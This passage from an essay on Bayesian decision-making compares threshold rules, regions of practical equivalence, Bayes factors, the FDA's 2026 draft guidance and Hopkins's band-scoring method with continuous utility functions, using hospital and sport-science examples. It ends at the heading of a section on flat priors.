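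The resulting q is not an estimate of the posterior. Suppose a programme does harm with probability 0.2, and adopting it has a utility of 1 if it does harm and 6 if it helps. With no restriction on q, the right-hand side is largest when q multiplies each posterior probability by its utility and rescales. The probability of harm then becomes

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 6) = 0.04

A hospital that reported this 4% as the risk of harm would badly mislead its patients. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) distinguishes posteriors that express beliefs from those that act as decision rules. A loss-calibrated q acts as a decision rule, so the hospital shouldn't reuse it for a different decision.

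The zero point of the utility scale also affects q, although it doesn't change which decision maximizes exact expected utility. Adding 100 to both utilities changes q's probability of harm from 4% to 19%, close to the true 20%. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues show that the adjustment is strongest when the lowest possible utility is zero and disappears as the added constant grows.

Their 2019 paper extended the method to continuous decisions, such as predicting a number. These often have losses with no upper limit, so adding a constant cannot make every utility positive. One solution subtracts the loss from a high percentile of typical losses and uses a straight-line approximation to the logarithm. The other uses the utility e^(−γ × loss), where γ is a positive constant. This utility is bounded and treats all very large losses as about equally bad.

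They compared the method with ordinary variational inference on two problems. The first used the eight-schools model, a standard test case with separate but related effects at eight schools, and a loss that penalised overestimates more than underestimates. Loss calibration lowered the average loss by about 1% on the same data they used to fit the model. The second problem was to predict how often 1,000 people listened to 100 musical artists. Loss calibration lowered the average loss on held-out data by 1–4%, but took about ten times as long as ordinary variational inference. For a hospital with one effect to estimate, such small gains do not justify giving up accurate posterior draws.

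Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao (2019) explain in *Risk-Sensitive Variational Bayes* that fitting q first and deciding afterwards can lead to a worse decision, because the fit concentrates on the posterior's main peak, which may not be the region that matters most for the decision. They also prove bounds on how far the decisions from ordinary and loss-calibrated inference can be from the best ones with a finite amount of data.

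Among more recent work, *Diffusion-DFL* (2025) uses diffusion models, which generate many possible outcomes, to represent uncertainty. It belongs to *decision-focused learning*, which trains a predictive model directly to reduce the loss from the resulting decisions. Plummer's framework, also more recent, helps an analyst decide which features of the posterior an approximation must preserve.

*Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) fits an ordinary variational approximation, then uses importance sampling to correct its errors when calculating the expected loss. The analyst can reuse the same fit for many decisions, and the weighted draws still represent beliefs about θ.

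Pareto k̂ can also check this correction, using the ratios of the posterior density to q. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (2018) recommends it as a general test of variational approximations, where a large value means q is far from the posterior. But an approximation can fit poorly overall and still work for a particular task. In simulated regressions, *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) found no clear relationship between k̂ and the difference in prediction error between variational inference and a Markov chain method. k̂ is therefore also worth computing for the ratios multiplied by the utilities.

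In the hospital's example, importance sampling can't correct a normal approximation to the Student t posterior, because the approximation's tails are too thin. An approximation with thicker tails avoids that problem, but the expected utility is still minus infinity if utility is exponential and the effects have no limit.

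## Threshold rules rewritten as utility functions

A threshold rule never produces an infinite expected utility, because the utility function behind it has only two values. Suppose that adopting the programme gains B, compared with usual care, if the true effect is above some minimum δ, and loses C if it isn't. Let P be the *exceedance probability*, the posterior probability that θ is above δ. The expected utility of adopting is then

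PB − (1 − P)C

which is positive when

P > C/(B + C)

A hospital that adopts whenever P exceeds a fixed level c makes the same choices as one that maximises expected utility with a loss c/(1 − c) times the gain. The loss is 1.5 times the gain for a 60% threshold, 9 times for 90%, 19 times for 95% and 39 times for 97.5%.

In the precise example, the probability that the effect exceeds 0.20 is 0.931, so adopting is better if C is less than about 13 times B. In the imprecise example, the probability is 0.66, so C must be less than about twice B. The 95% rule rejects both programmes because it sets C at 19 times B.

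In the precise example, about four-fifths of the probability below 0.20 belongs to effects between 0 and 0.20, where patients benefit slightly and the hospital has spent too much. A ratio of 19 might make sense if every failure were instead a disaster. The step function assigns the same loss C to an effect of 0.19 as to an effect of −1.20, so raising C to allow for severe harm also raises the penalty for a benefit that falls just short of 0.20.

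### A reversal between two programmes

Because it ignores effect sizes, a threshold rule can accept the worse of two programmes and reject the better one. Suppose the effect of programme A has a normal posterior with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.05, and the effect of programme B has a normal posterior with mean 0.60 and standard deviation 0.30.

| | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
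| Probability that θ exceeds 0.20 | 0.977 | 0.909 |
| Verdict of a 95% rule | Adopt | Reject |
| Expected effect | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Expected utility with k = 5 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| The same, minus a fixed cost of 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.39 |

Programme B's expected effect is twice as large as Programme A's, and weighting harm five times as heavily barely changes B's expected utility. Programme A would become the better choice only with a harm factor of about 119 or, with an exponential utility function, an r above 6.9. At r = 6.9, a harm of 0.60 is about 60 times as bad as a benefit of 0.60 is good, and an effect of 0.30 already has 87% of the maximum possible utility.

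The formula for the required probability still works when gains and losses vary in size, provided B is the average gain over effects above δ and C is the average loss over effects below it. If net utility is θ − 0.20, programme B's average gain is 0.45 and its average loss is 0.14, so adopting it requires an exceedance probability of 0.23. Adopting programme A requires 0.15. The right cut-off differs between the programmes because the averages depend on each programme's posterior.

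The ranking by exceedance probability also depends on the chosen minimum. Programme A has the higher probability for any minimum below 0.24, and programme B for any minimum above it. A hospital could easily have picked 0.25 instead of 0.20. At 0.25, the probabilities are 0.84 for A and 0.88 for B, so a 95% rule rejects both. Harrell criticises trial designers in *Goal-Driven Flexible Bayesian Design* for pretending to know the smallest important difference exactly.

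Admitting uncertainty about the minimum turns the step into a smooth curve. Suppose the hospital's uncertainty about δ follows a normal distribution with mean 0.20 and standard deviation s. Averaging the step over the possible minimums gives the S-shaped curve Φ((θ − 0.20)/s), apart from its scale and zero point. The exceedance probability becomes

P = Φ((μ − 0.20)/√(σ² + s²))

With s = 0.10, P falls from 0.977 to 0.81 for programme A, but only from 0.909 to 0.90 for programme B. Programme A's apparent advantage depended on knowing the minimum to within a few hundredths.

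### A cut-off for action doesn't require a step

A hospital that can only adopt or not adopt needs a threshold, but its utility function needn't jump there. Suppose net utility is a smooth function of effect size, negative below some value and positive above it. For a normal posterior with a given standard deviation, there is then a single posterior mean above which the hospital should adopt. If the function always increases, this is because moving the whole posterior upwards raises the utility at every point.

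The exponential curve gives the cut-off directly. If the hospital needs a certainty equivalent of at least 0.20, it should adopt when

μ > 0.20 + rσ²/2

The 95% rule can also be written as a cut-off on the mean, μ > 0.20 + 1.645σ. The table compares this rule with two smooth utility functions.

| Posterior standard deviation | 95% rule for θ > 0.20 | Exponential, r = 2 | k = 5 and a cost of 0.20 |
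|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 0.485 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

All three cut-offs rise as the posterior gets wider, but the 95% rule's cut-off is far higher. Under the smooth curves, the cut-off also depends on how serious the harm would be. At a standard deviation of 0.485 and a cost of 0.20, it is 0.28 with a harm factor of 2, 0.41 with a factor of 5 and 0.52 with a factor of 10. The 95% rule uses 1.645 whether failure means a sore knee or a permanent injury.

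Another problem with fixed levels is that the exponential cut-off corresponds to a different probability for each posterior width. At the cut-off, the probability that θ exceeds 0.20 is Φ(rσ/2), where σ is the posterior standard deviation. A 95% rule gives the same cut-off only if r = 3.29/σ, which is 6.8 when σ is 0.485, 12 when it is 0.27 and 66 when it is 0.05. If a larger trial reduces σ from 0.485 to 0.05, a hospital that follows the rule therefore acts as if its aversion to risk had risen almost tenfold, although nothing about its patients has changed.

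### The region of practical equivalence

Some rules allow a third verdict, undecided. A *region of practical equivalence* is a range of effects around zero, such as −0.20 to 0.20, that the analyst treats as practically zero. The psychologist John Kruschke has long promoted a rule that compares this region with a 95% *highest-density interval*, the shortest interval containing 95% of the posterior probability. The analyst concludes that there is an effect if the interval lies entirely outside the region, accepts that there is practically none if it lies entirely inside, and otherwise remains undecided.

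In the precise example, the interval runs from 0.07 to 1.13 and overlaps the region, so the verdict is undecided, even though the expected effect is three times the smallest important effect.

Liao, Midya and Berg (2019), in *Connecting Bayes factor and the Region of Practical Equivalence (ROPE)*, point out that this verdict is the same whether an interval lies almost entirely on one side or is spread more evenly. They propose reporting the posterior probability of each hypothesis and choosing one when its probability exceeds 95%. This rule follows from a simple loss function. Zou, Fazia and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Mendelian randomization testing of interval causal null hypotheses*, use a loss function of the same form to evaluate tests of whether obesity and similar exposures cause disease.

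| Verdict | Loss if the effect is inside the region | Loss if it is outside |
|---|---|---|
| No practical effect | 0 | 1 |
| Undecided | a | a |
| Effect | 1 | 0 |

Let q be the posterior probability that the effect lies outside the region. The expected loss is q for declaring no practical effect, a for remaining undecided, and 1 − q for declaring an effect. If a is below one half, the analyst should declare an effect when q is above 1 − a, declare no practical effect when q is below a, and otherwise remain undecided. Setting a = 0.05 gives the 95% version of the rule. In the precise example q is 0.932, so remaining undecided has the lowest expected loss, at 0.05, slightly below the 0.068 for declaring an effect and far below the 0.932 for declaring no practical effect.

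Zou and colleagues recommend a large a for analysts who want to make cautious claims and can leave some cases undecided. The formula implies that these analysts need a small a, because a larger a penalizes indecision more heavily. At a = 0.5 or more, an analyst never does better by remaining undecided. Their own test uses posterior odds of 10 to 1 in either direction, which corresponds to a = 1/11, or a required probability of 0.91. By that standard, the precise example shows an effect.

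Kruschke's interval rule needs a slightly different loss function. For a normal posterior, the rule follows from treating whether θ is above −0.20 and whether it is above 0.20 as separate questions, each answered yes, no or undecided. Each wrong answer adds 1 to the total loss, and each undecided answer adds 0.025. To minimize expected loss, the analyst answers yes or no only when the chance of being wrong is below 2.5%, which happens exactly when the boundary lies outside the 95% interval.

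This version separates two questions that the label "undecided" combines. In the precise example, the probability of an effect below −0.20 is 0.15%, so the answer to the first question is a confident yes, which is most of what a hospital worried mainly about harming patients needs to know. Only the second question remains open, with a 6.9% probability that the effect is below 0.20.

Liao and colleagues' version also has a weakness, because it combines benefit and harm in one hypothesis. A posterior with mean 0 and standard deviation 5 puts 97% of its probability outside the region, so the result under their rule is that there is an effect, although benefit and harm are equally likely. Under Kruschke's rule, the result is undecided. For a choice about adopting a programme, only the upper boundary separates success from failure, and the exceedance probability already gives the probability that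 the effect is above it.

With a skewed posterior, the interval rule can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the log hazard ratio has a normal posterior with mean −0.48 and standard deviation 0.20, and the region of equivalence covers hazard ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The highest-density interval calculated on the log scale corresponds to hazard ratios from 0.42 to 0.92, which overlaps the region. On the hazard ratio scale, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.89 and lies entirely below the region. The probability that the ratio is below 0.90 is 0.97 on both scales. A loss function that depends only on the true effect leads to the same decision on either scale, because expressing an effect on a different scale doesn't change its loss.

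Declaring no practical effect doesn't settle what to do either. If the posterior mean is 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the 95% interval lies inside the region of practical equivalence. A hospital should still adopt the programme if it is free, because it would gain 0.15 at almost no risk. The region's boundary is the right cut-off only when it reflects the cost of acting.

### Bayes factors

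A *Bayes factor* measures how much more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Multiplying it by the prior odds gives the posterior odds:

P(H₁ | data)/P(H₀ | data) = BF × P(H₁)/P(H₀)

Here H₁ might be that the programme has an effect and H₀ that it has none. If acting gains B under H₁ and loses C under H₀, the hospital should act when the posterior odds exceed C/B, which means

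BF > (C/B) × P(H₀)/P(H₁)

A cut-off on the Bayes factor alone therefore does not imply a fixed ratio of loss to gain. At even prior odds, a cut-off of 10 implies a loss 10 times the gain. If H₁ had a prior probability of 10%, the same cut-off would imply a loss 1.1 times the gain.

The usual cut-offs come from verbal scales. Kelter (2020), in *How to choose between different Bayesian posterior indices for hypothesis testing*, compares four of them, including one by Harold Jeffreys, who invented the Bayes factor. Jeffreys called a Bayes factor between 3 and 10 substantial evidence and one between 10 and 30 strong. A later scale calls these ranges moderate and substantial. Kelter considers these differences slight, and they probably are for describing evidence, but none of the labels reflects the consequences of a mistake.

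Schad, Nicenboim and colleagues (2021), in *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors*, argue that conventional cut-offs in cognitive science contain implicit utility functions. They simulated 498 experiments, about half of them with no true effect, and assigned utilities to the four possible results of claiming or not claiming a discovery.

| | Effect exists | No effect |
|---|---|---|
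| Claim a discovery | 10 | −50 |
| Make no claim | −5 | 5 |

Claiming a discovery whenever H₁ was the more probable hypothesis gave an average utility of 2.50, because it produced 23 false discoveries. Requiring a Bayes factor of at least 10 removed all of these and raised the average to 3.56. The best cut-off was 7, which found 52% of the real effects, compared with 48% at 10.

The utilities imply a cut-off lower than 7. When an effect exists, claiming it is worth 10 − (−5) = 15 more than making no claim. When there is no effect, claiming one is worth 55 less. At even prior odds, the best cut-off is therefore 55/15, or about 3.7. The cut-off of 7 is probably due to chance in the sample. One false discovery offsets almost four true ones, so a few extra null experiments with Bayes factors between 3.7 and 7 would be enough to move the best cut-off. Schad and colleagues expect the jagged curve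 of average utility to become smooth with more simulations.

They also concede that their four utilities are rather arbitrary, and that nobody has a good procedure for measuring the harm done by a false published finding. They suggest instead reporting the evidence without making a decision. Researchers can do that, but a hospital has to choose some form of care for its patients.

Bayes factors also depend heavily on the prior for the effect size. Suppose the precise example comes from a trial with an estimate of 0.60 and a standard error of 0.27, the prior is normal with mean zero, and H₁ is the hypothesis that the effect is larger than 0.20 in either direction. Liao and colleagues show that the Bayes factor is then the posterior odds of H₁ divided by its prior odds, which an analyst can calculate by counting posterior draws.

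| Prior standard deviation | Posterior probability of H₁ | Bayes factor for H₁ | Expected utility with k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 3.0 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.59 |

Widening the prior makes H₁ slightly more probable after the trial, yet the Bayes factor changes from 3 in favour of H₁ to 4.5 against it. The wide prior spreads H₁ over enormous effects that the data contradict, which lowers the Bayes factor for H₁. But it also gives H₁ a prior probability of 98%, which compensates for this in the posterior. Expected utility includes this prior probability, which a cut-off on the Bayes factor leaves out, and favours a free programme in every row.

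Schad and colleagues object to judging an effect by whether a credible interval excludes zero, because such an interval doesn't measure the evidence against an effect of exactly zero. A hospital that takes that possibility seriously could give it a prior probability of one half, and otherwise use the prior with standard deviation 1. The Bayes factor against zero is then 2.6, which the usual scales class as barely worth mentioning, and the probability of a non-zero effect rises to 0.72. But the expected effect is 0.72 × 0.56 = 0.40, so the hospital should adopt the programme even at a cost of 0.20. Weak evidence that an effect exists can still justify acting if the effect would probably be large and harm is unlikely.

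### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

In its draft guidance, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) writes its threshold rule as Pr(d > a) > c, where d is the treatment effect θ, a is the minimum effect δ and c is the required probability. It describes three ways to choose a and c.

**Calibration to an error rate.** For a trial meant to show superiority, the sponsor sets a to zero, then chooses c so that a drug with no effect would succeed at most 2.5% of the time. With a flat prior, a normal estimate and a single analysis, this gives c = 0.975, which weights the harm of a wrong approval 39 times as heavily as the benefit of a right one. The precise example passes because its probability of an effect above zero is 0.987. It fails the 95% rule for effects above 0.20, even though that rule's implied loss ratio is only about half as large, because that rule also treats effects between zero and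 0.20 as failures.

Calibration makes little sense with an informative prior. In a trial with a standard error of 0.30, calibration requires an estimate above 0.59 whatever the prior. A sceptical prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.60 then gives c = 0.960, and a favourable one with mean 0.30 and standard deviation 0.30 gives c = 0.982. The implied loss ratio rises from 24 to 54 only because calibration cancels the prior's influence. The FDA suggests calibration for complex adaptive designs and for priors with little information.

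**Direct interpretation.** If the prior accurately summarises the existing evidence, the sponsor and the agency can ask whether a 1 − c chance that the drug is ineffective (2% at c = 0.98) is small enough in the circumstances. This judgement comes closer to weighing consequences, since a chance that is acceptable for a fatal disease with no treatment may be unacceptable for a mild disease. But it still doesn't depend on how large the benefit might be.

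The guidance allows criteria based on benefit–risk assessment or decision theory. In the simplest version, a is high enough for the benefit to outweigh the drug's risks. More complex versions can account for how serious the disease is and whether other treatments exist. The guidance also allows criteria that minimise expected loss, with a loss function that covers both safety and effectiveness. A continuous utility curve would fit this description.

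However, the guidance gives no worked example of a loss function and no numbers for the harm of approving an ineffective drug or rejecting an effective one. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a statistics blog post, welcomes the passage but calls it highly generic. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek also find the advice on success criteria less concrete than the advice on priors, though they see some merit in leaving room for case-by-case decisions. They consider the FDA's willingness to drop error-rate control for informative priors a major break with the past.

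FDA accepted comments on the draft guidance until March 2026. According to RAPS (2026), drugmakers asked for more case examples and for confirmation that Bayesian methods are suitable beyond children's medicines and rare diseases. The guidance does not appear to be final. FDA's short summary, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), still called it a draft in a copy from early May, and there was no sign of a final version by late November.

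Regulators have reasons to prefer a fixed criterion, and hospitals may not share them. Companies need to know in advance what counts as a successful trial, and a published threshold is harder to relax under pressure. Gelman and colleagues stress that sponsors and the agency should agree on success criteria beforehand, and they cite a survey of 912 applications in which the FDA did not consistently refer to its earlier reasoning. But a sponsor and the agency can agree on a utility curve before a trial just as they agree on a and c, and the curve would show how much harm they would accept for how much benefit.

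## Scoring effects in bands instead of on a curve

A band rule keeps more information than a threshold rule because larger effects get higher scores. Hopkins's method for sport scientists, for example, uses six bands for a standardised mean difference.

1. Divide the possible benefits into bands with limits at 0.2, 0.6, 1.2, 2.0 and 4.0. These limits are worth 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points.
2. Give every effect in a band the midpoint of the scores at the band's two limits. An effect between 0.2 and 0.6 scores 2 points, and one between 0 and 0.2 scores 0.5.
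3. Score harms in the same way with a minus sign, and multiply them by a harm factor, which is 5 by default.
4. Multiply each band's score by its posterior probability and add up the results.
5. Subtract points for costs and harmful side effects, and add points for beneficial ones.
6. Adopt the programme if the total is at least 1 point.

In the precise example, with a normal posterior and no costs, the calculation fits in a small table.

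| Effect | Score | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 to −0.2 | −10 | 0.002 | −0.02 |
| −0.2 to 0 | −2.5 | 0.012 | −0.03 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.431 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 to 1.2 | 4 | 0.487 | 1.95 |
| 1.2 to 2.0 | 6 | 0.013 | 0.08 |

The total is 2.87, so the hospital should adopt. Hopkins reports 2.8. His spreadsheet uses a Student t posterior, which puts slightly more probability on harm, and this probably explains part of the gap.

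Keeping usual care scores zero, so once the hospital has subtracted every cost, any positive total favours adoption. Requiring a minimum of 1 point is equivalent to subtracting a further cost worth an effect of 0.20, so a hospital that has already entered the programme's cost in step 5 may be counting it twice. Hopkins lets users change the minimum.

### Where the points come from

Hopkins wanted a scale that people could picture, so each point represents a change of one in ten. An intervention with a hazard ratio of 0.90 for injuries prevents about one injury in every ten and scores 1 point, while one with a ratio of 0.50 prevents about five and scores 5. One extra medal in every ten races also scores 1 point. The shared scale lets users weigh one outcome against another.

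Equal counts may not have equal value, though. Preventing one injury in ten may matter much more to a team than winning one extra race in ten, or much less if the injuries are minor. A standardised difference has no events to count, so its scores depend on the judgement that an effect of 0.6 is worth three times as much as one of 0.2, and an effect of 2.0 only seven times as much.

Hopkins says that nobody has validated the method empirically. Validation would mean checking whether people's own trade-offs match the points, whether the method's recommendations agree with those of experienced practitioners, and whether following the method's recommendations leads to better results. In the meantime, he advises treating them as provisional.

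### Joining the points with straight lines

Hopkins assigns his points to the band limits, so the simplest continuous version joins them with straight lines. The score rises by 5 points per unit of effect between 0 and 0.6, by 3.3 between 0.6 and 1.2, by 2.5 between 1.2 and 2.0, and by 1 between 2.0 and 4.0. A harm scores minus five times as much as a benefit of the same size.

A normal posterior gives an exact expected score. Let L be the expected harm, as before, and let X(t) be the average amount by which θ exceeds t, counting zero when it doesn't:

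X(t) = σφ((μ − t)/σ) + (μ − t)Φ((μ − t)/σ)

Each bend in the line contributes one term. In the precise example, the bends below zero and above 1.2 are too far out to matter, which leaves

EU ≈ 5μ − 20L − 1.67X(0.6) − 0.83X(1.2)
 = 3.00 − 0.025 − 0.180 − 0.001 = 2.79

| | Bands | Straight lines | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise example | 2.87 | 2.79 | Adopt |
| Imprecise example | 0.64 | 0.72 | Keep usual care |

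The two versions differ by only 0.08 points in each case and lead to the same recommendations. The difference is small because both posteriors spread over several bands. Each band scores effects in its lower half too high and those in its upper half too low, and these errors largely cancel.

### What happens at the edge of a band

The errors stop cancelling when the posterior is narrow. Suppose the hospital knows that the effect is 0.59 and that the programme's cost is worth 1.5 points. The band score is 2, so the net score is 0.5 and the hospital keeps usual care. On the straight line, the effect is worth 2.95 points, so the net score is 1.45 and the hospital adopts the programme. If the effect were 0.61, the band score would jump to 4 and the net score to 2.5. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that increase of 0.02 in the effect is 0.3 test points.

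Bands can also score an effect too high. After subtracting a cost of 0.9 points, an effect known to be 0.25 scores 1.1 in bands and 0.35 on the line. The jumps between bands are larger for harmful effects. With a harm factor of 5, the score drops from −2.5 to −10 at an effect of −0.2, and from −10 to −20 at −0.6.

A larger trial can therefore turn a right decision into a wrong one. In the following table, the posterior mean is 0.55 and the cost is again 1.5 points. The group sizes assume a flat prior, which makes the posterior standard deviation about √(2/n) with n people per group.

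| People per group | Posterior standard deviation | Net score in bands | Net score on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 0.27 | 1.14 | 1.07 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 1.12 | 1.22 |
| 800 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 1.24 |
| Effect known exactly | 0 | 0.50 | 1.25 |

With 27 or 200 people per group, the hospital adopts whether effects are scored in bands or on a curve. With 800, it keeps usual care under the band score, even though the estimate is the same and the risk of harm is almost zero. The narrower posterior has 84% of its probability in the band just below 0.6, where every effect scores 2 points, and less of it above 0.6, where effects score 4.

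The mistake matters little here, because the hospital forgoes a net score only 0.24 points above its minimum, which is worth an effect of about 0.05. Sport science studies often use groups of ten, which give a posterior standard deviation of about 0.45, so a posterior will rarely fit inside one band. But the posterior from an online experiment with hundreds of thousands of users may well fit inside one. The company would then score improvements of 0.25 and 0.55 at 2 points each and couldn't tell from the scores which to build first.

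### Extra parameters and difficult integrals

The straight-line version has neither the extra parameters nor the awkward integral that led Hopkins to avoid a continuous function. Its only parameters are his own limits, points and harm factor. It also removes an assumption, because the analyst no longer has to treat effects of 0.21 and 0.59 as equally good.

For hazard ratios below 1, the continuous version is simpler than the bands. The limits are 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, and their scores of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 all lie on a single line:

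score = 10 × (1 − hazard ratio)

This is just the number of events prevented out of every ten.

With straight lines between the points, the integral takes one short formula per bend if the posterior is normal, or a spreadsheet grid if it isn't. Hopkins suggests that a later version of his method could fit a polynomial to the same points and integrate it in a statistics package. Straight lines avoid the need for a package and the risk that the polynomial turns down or shoots up beyond the last point.

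He also argues that a continuous function would require formal elicitation, such as standard gambles. That is a fair warning, but it applies to any utility function, including bands, because somebody still has to decide that a moderate effect deserves twice as many points as a small one. His list of missing evidence includes elicitation studies.

Bands make the calculation easy to explain. The table for the precise example shows that about two-thirds of the score comes from effects between 0.6 and 1.2. An analyst who uses the line can report the same breakdown by integrating over each band separately.

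### Wider intervals and individual variation

According to Hopkins, wider credible intervals lower the expected score. When the scoring line is made of straight segments, this holds for most programmes worth considering, because the line bends downwards at 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 2.0. It can fail for programmes that are probably harmful, since the line flattens as harms grow. For example, an effect known to be −0.60 scores −15, while an even chance of −0.20 or −1.00 has an expected score of −13.3, although the hospital would reject both programmes.

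With bands, uncertainty can raise the score of a good programme too. An effect known to be 0.59 scores 2 points, but a posterior with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.10 scores 2.92, because 46% of its probability lies above 0.6. With the continuous utility function, the same loss of precision lowers the score from 2.95 to 2.89. A hospital that paid for better evidence and confirmed the estimate of 0.59 could therefore see the band score fall by almost a point.

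Hopkins scores the average effect, so variation between individuals does not change his expected score. If the hospital instead applies the line to each patient's own effect, and these effects have a standard deviation of 0.30, the expected score falls from 2.79 to 2.48 in the precise example and from 0.72 to 0.20 in the imprecise one.

These changes don't alter either decision, but larger variation can. In Hopkins's trial with an average effect of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.50 among individuals, the average effect scores 2 points, but scoring each person's effect in bands gives −0.9.

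He brings individual variation back as an ethical check. If more than about 5–10% of people would be harmed overall, he asks users to reconsider, even when the expected score is high. A coach responsible for each athlete may be unwilling to harm one in ten to benefit the rest. Scoring individual effects would include part of this concern in the calculation, but not whether the athletes had agreed to the risk.

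### Two injury-prevention trials

The bands are a recent addition to an older method. Hopkins and Alan Batterham introduced *magnitude-based inference* in 2006, and it has gone by the name of magnitude-based decisions since 2019. It calculates the probabilities that an effect is beneficial, trivial or harmful, but assigns no utilities. Hopkins (2022), in *Replacing statistical significance and non-significance with better approaches to sampling uncertainty*, describes the version for clinical and practical decisions. A treatment is worth considering if the probability of benefit is above 25% and the probability of harm is below 0.5%. A less strict version compares the odds of benefit with the odds of harm and requires a ratio above 66. That is the ratio at exactly 25% and 0.5%:

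(0.25/0.75) / (0.005/0.995) ≈ 66

The precise example passes both versions. The imprecise example has a 66% chance of a benefit greater than 0.20 and an 11% chance of a harm greater than 0.20, so the odds ratio is only 16 and the verdict is "unclear". The band scores lead to the same two decisions.

Hopkins's 2025 paper compares the methods on two hypothetical trials of a warm-up routine. The observed hazard ratio for injury was 0.70 in both, but the second trial had more data.

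| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean hazard ratio | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| 90% credible interval | 0.40 to 1.26 | 0.51 to 0.98 |
| p-value | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Strict older rule | Unclear | Unclear |
| Odds ratio of benefit to harm | 26 | 620 |
| Odds-ratio rule | Unclear | Likely beneficial |
| Expected score, harm factor 5 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Expected score, harm factor 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
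| Expected score if bias means the true ratio is 0.80 | −0.5 | 1.4 |
| Hopkins's conclusion | Get more data | Implement |

The second trial shows the value of expected scores. A significance test and the strict older rule would both withhold the routine, although its likely benefit is large compared with the risk. Scoring with straight lines instead of bands changes neither recommendation. With lognormal posteriors fitted to the means and intervals in the table, both methods give expected scores of about 1.3 for the first trial and 2.6 for the second.

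For the first trial, Hopkins doesn't follow his own criterion. The score of 1.5 is above the minimum, but he recommends more data because a higher harm factor, a modest cost or some bias in the trial would bring the score below 1. He also worries about the share of individuals who might be harmed. The score is one input to his judgement, so two users with the same score could reasonably reach different conclusions.

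Hopkins warns that a benefit can be "unlikely" under the older labels while the expected score is still above 1. His example is a standardised effect with a 90% interval from 0.05 to 0.25. With a normal posterior, however, the band score is 0.79. The score can't reach 1 when a benefit is "unlikely", because even a 25% chance of 2 points and a 75% chance of 0.5 points average only 0.875.

A more serious conflict comes from the strict rule's fixed limit on harm. Suppose one programme's effect has a posterior mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.12. It has a 25.2% probability of benefit and a 0.4% probability of harm, so it just passes. A second programme, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.36, has a 92% probability of benefit, but its verdict is "unclear" because its probability of harm is 0.6%. On the straight line, the first programme scores 0.40 and the second 3.09.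 The odds-ratio rule improves on this by accepting both programmes, but it doesn't rank them.

### The dispute over magnitude-based inference

Statisticians had criticized the older method's probabilities, and the claims researchers based on them, for years before Hopkins added utilities.

In *Magnitude-based Inference*, Welsh and Knight (2015) worked out the method's formulas from its spreadsheets, because its developers hadn't published them in mathematical notation. They found that the "chance of benefit" was one minus the p-value from a one-sided test of whether the effect exceeds the smallest important value. It could also be read as an approximate posterior probability under a particular vague prior.

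They then simulated 10,000 trials with 20 people per group and no true effect. Under the default settings for non-clinical research, the method found a beneficial or harmful effect in 54% of the trials. Under the clinical settings, it reported a benefit in 5.7% and a harm in 65.7%. These two errors have very different consequences for a hospital, because a false report of harm leads it to reject a useless programme, which it should do anyway. But if a researcher publishes either finding, the claim is false.

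Welsh and Knight also examined the claim that the method needs only about a third of the usual sample size. The sample was smaller because the spreadsheet's formula doubled the effect that the study was supposed to detect, which divides the required sample by four. Stricter error settings then raised that reduced sample by about a third. Welsh and Knight recommended confidence intervals or a fully Bayesian analysis with a well-justified prior.

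Hopkins and Batterham answered with their own simulations in 2016. *Error Rates, Decisive Outcomes and Publication Bias* compared five methods and concluded that magnitude-based inference had error rates comparable to those of significance tests and often lower. In *The Problem with "Magnitude-based Inference"* (2018), Sainani reran their code and corrected what she considered mistakes in their definitions of error. She found that the method produced two to six times as many false positives as standard tests at the small and moderate sample sizes Hopkins and Batterham recommended, and she advised researchers to stop using it.

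Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Hopkins and Batterham argue in their reply, *The Vindication of Magnitude-Based Inference* (2018), that calling a trivial effect "likely beneficial" isn't an error, because the label allows for a 5–25% chance that the effect isn't beneficial. They also exclude "unclear" results, reasoning that a researcher who makes no decision can't make an error. Yet they accept that Sainani's rates are consistent with their own. With 50 people per group and a true effect that was zero or trivially positive, their clinical method made false-positive errors about 15–70% of the time, compared with 5–40% for significance tests.

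The word "likely" conveys uncertainty to readers only if researchers keep that uncertainty in their conclusions. *Systematic review of the use of "magnitude-based inference" in sports science* (Lohse, Sainani and colleagues, 2020) examined 232 papers that used the method. In 43% of them, researchers drew conclusions from effects that were merely "likely", and in 38% from effects that were only "possible". None required "very likely". With 8 to 15 people per group, Lohse and colleagues estimate that a useless intervention would produce a "likely" effect 12–22% of the time and at least a "possible" one 22–45% of the time. The median paper ran 30 tests related to its main hypotheses, which gave it many chances to find an effect.

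Hopkins replies that only "very likely" effects count as decisive, and that peer reviewers should catch researchers who claim more. He also cites a comment on the review which found that most of the papers had not misused the method in this way.

### Is a flat prior harmless?

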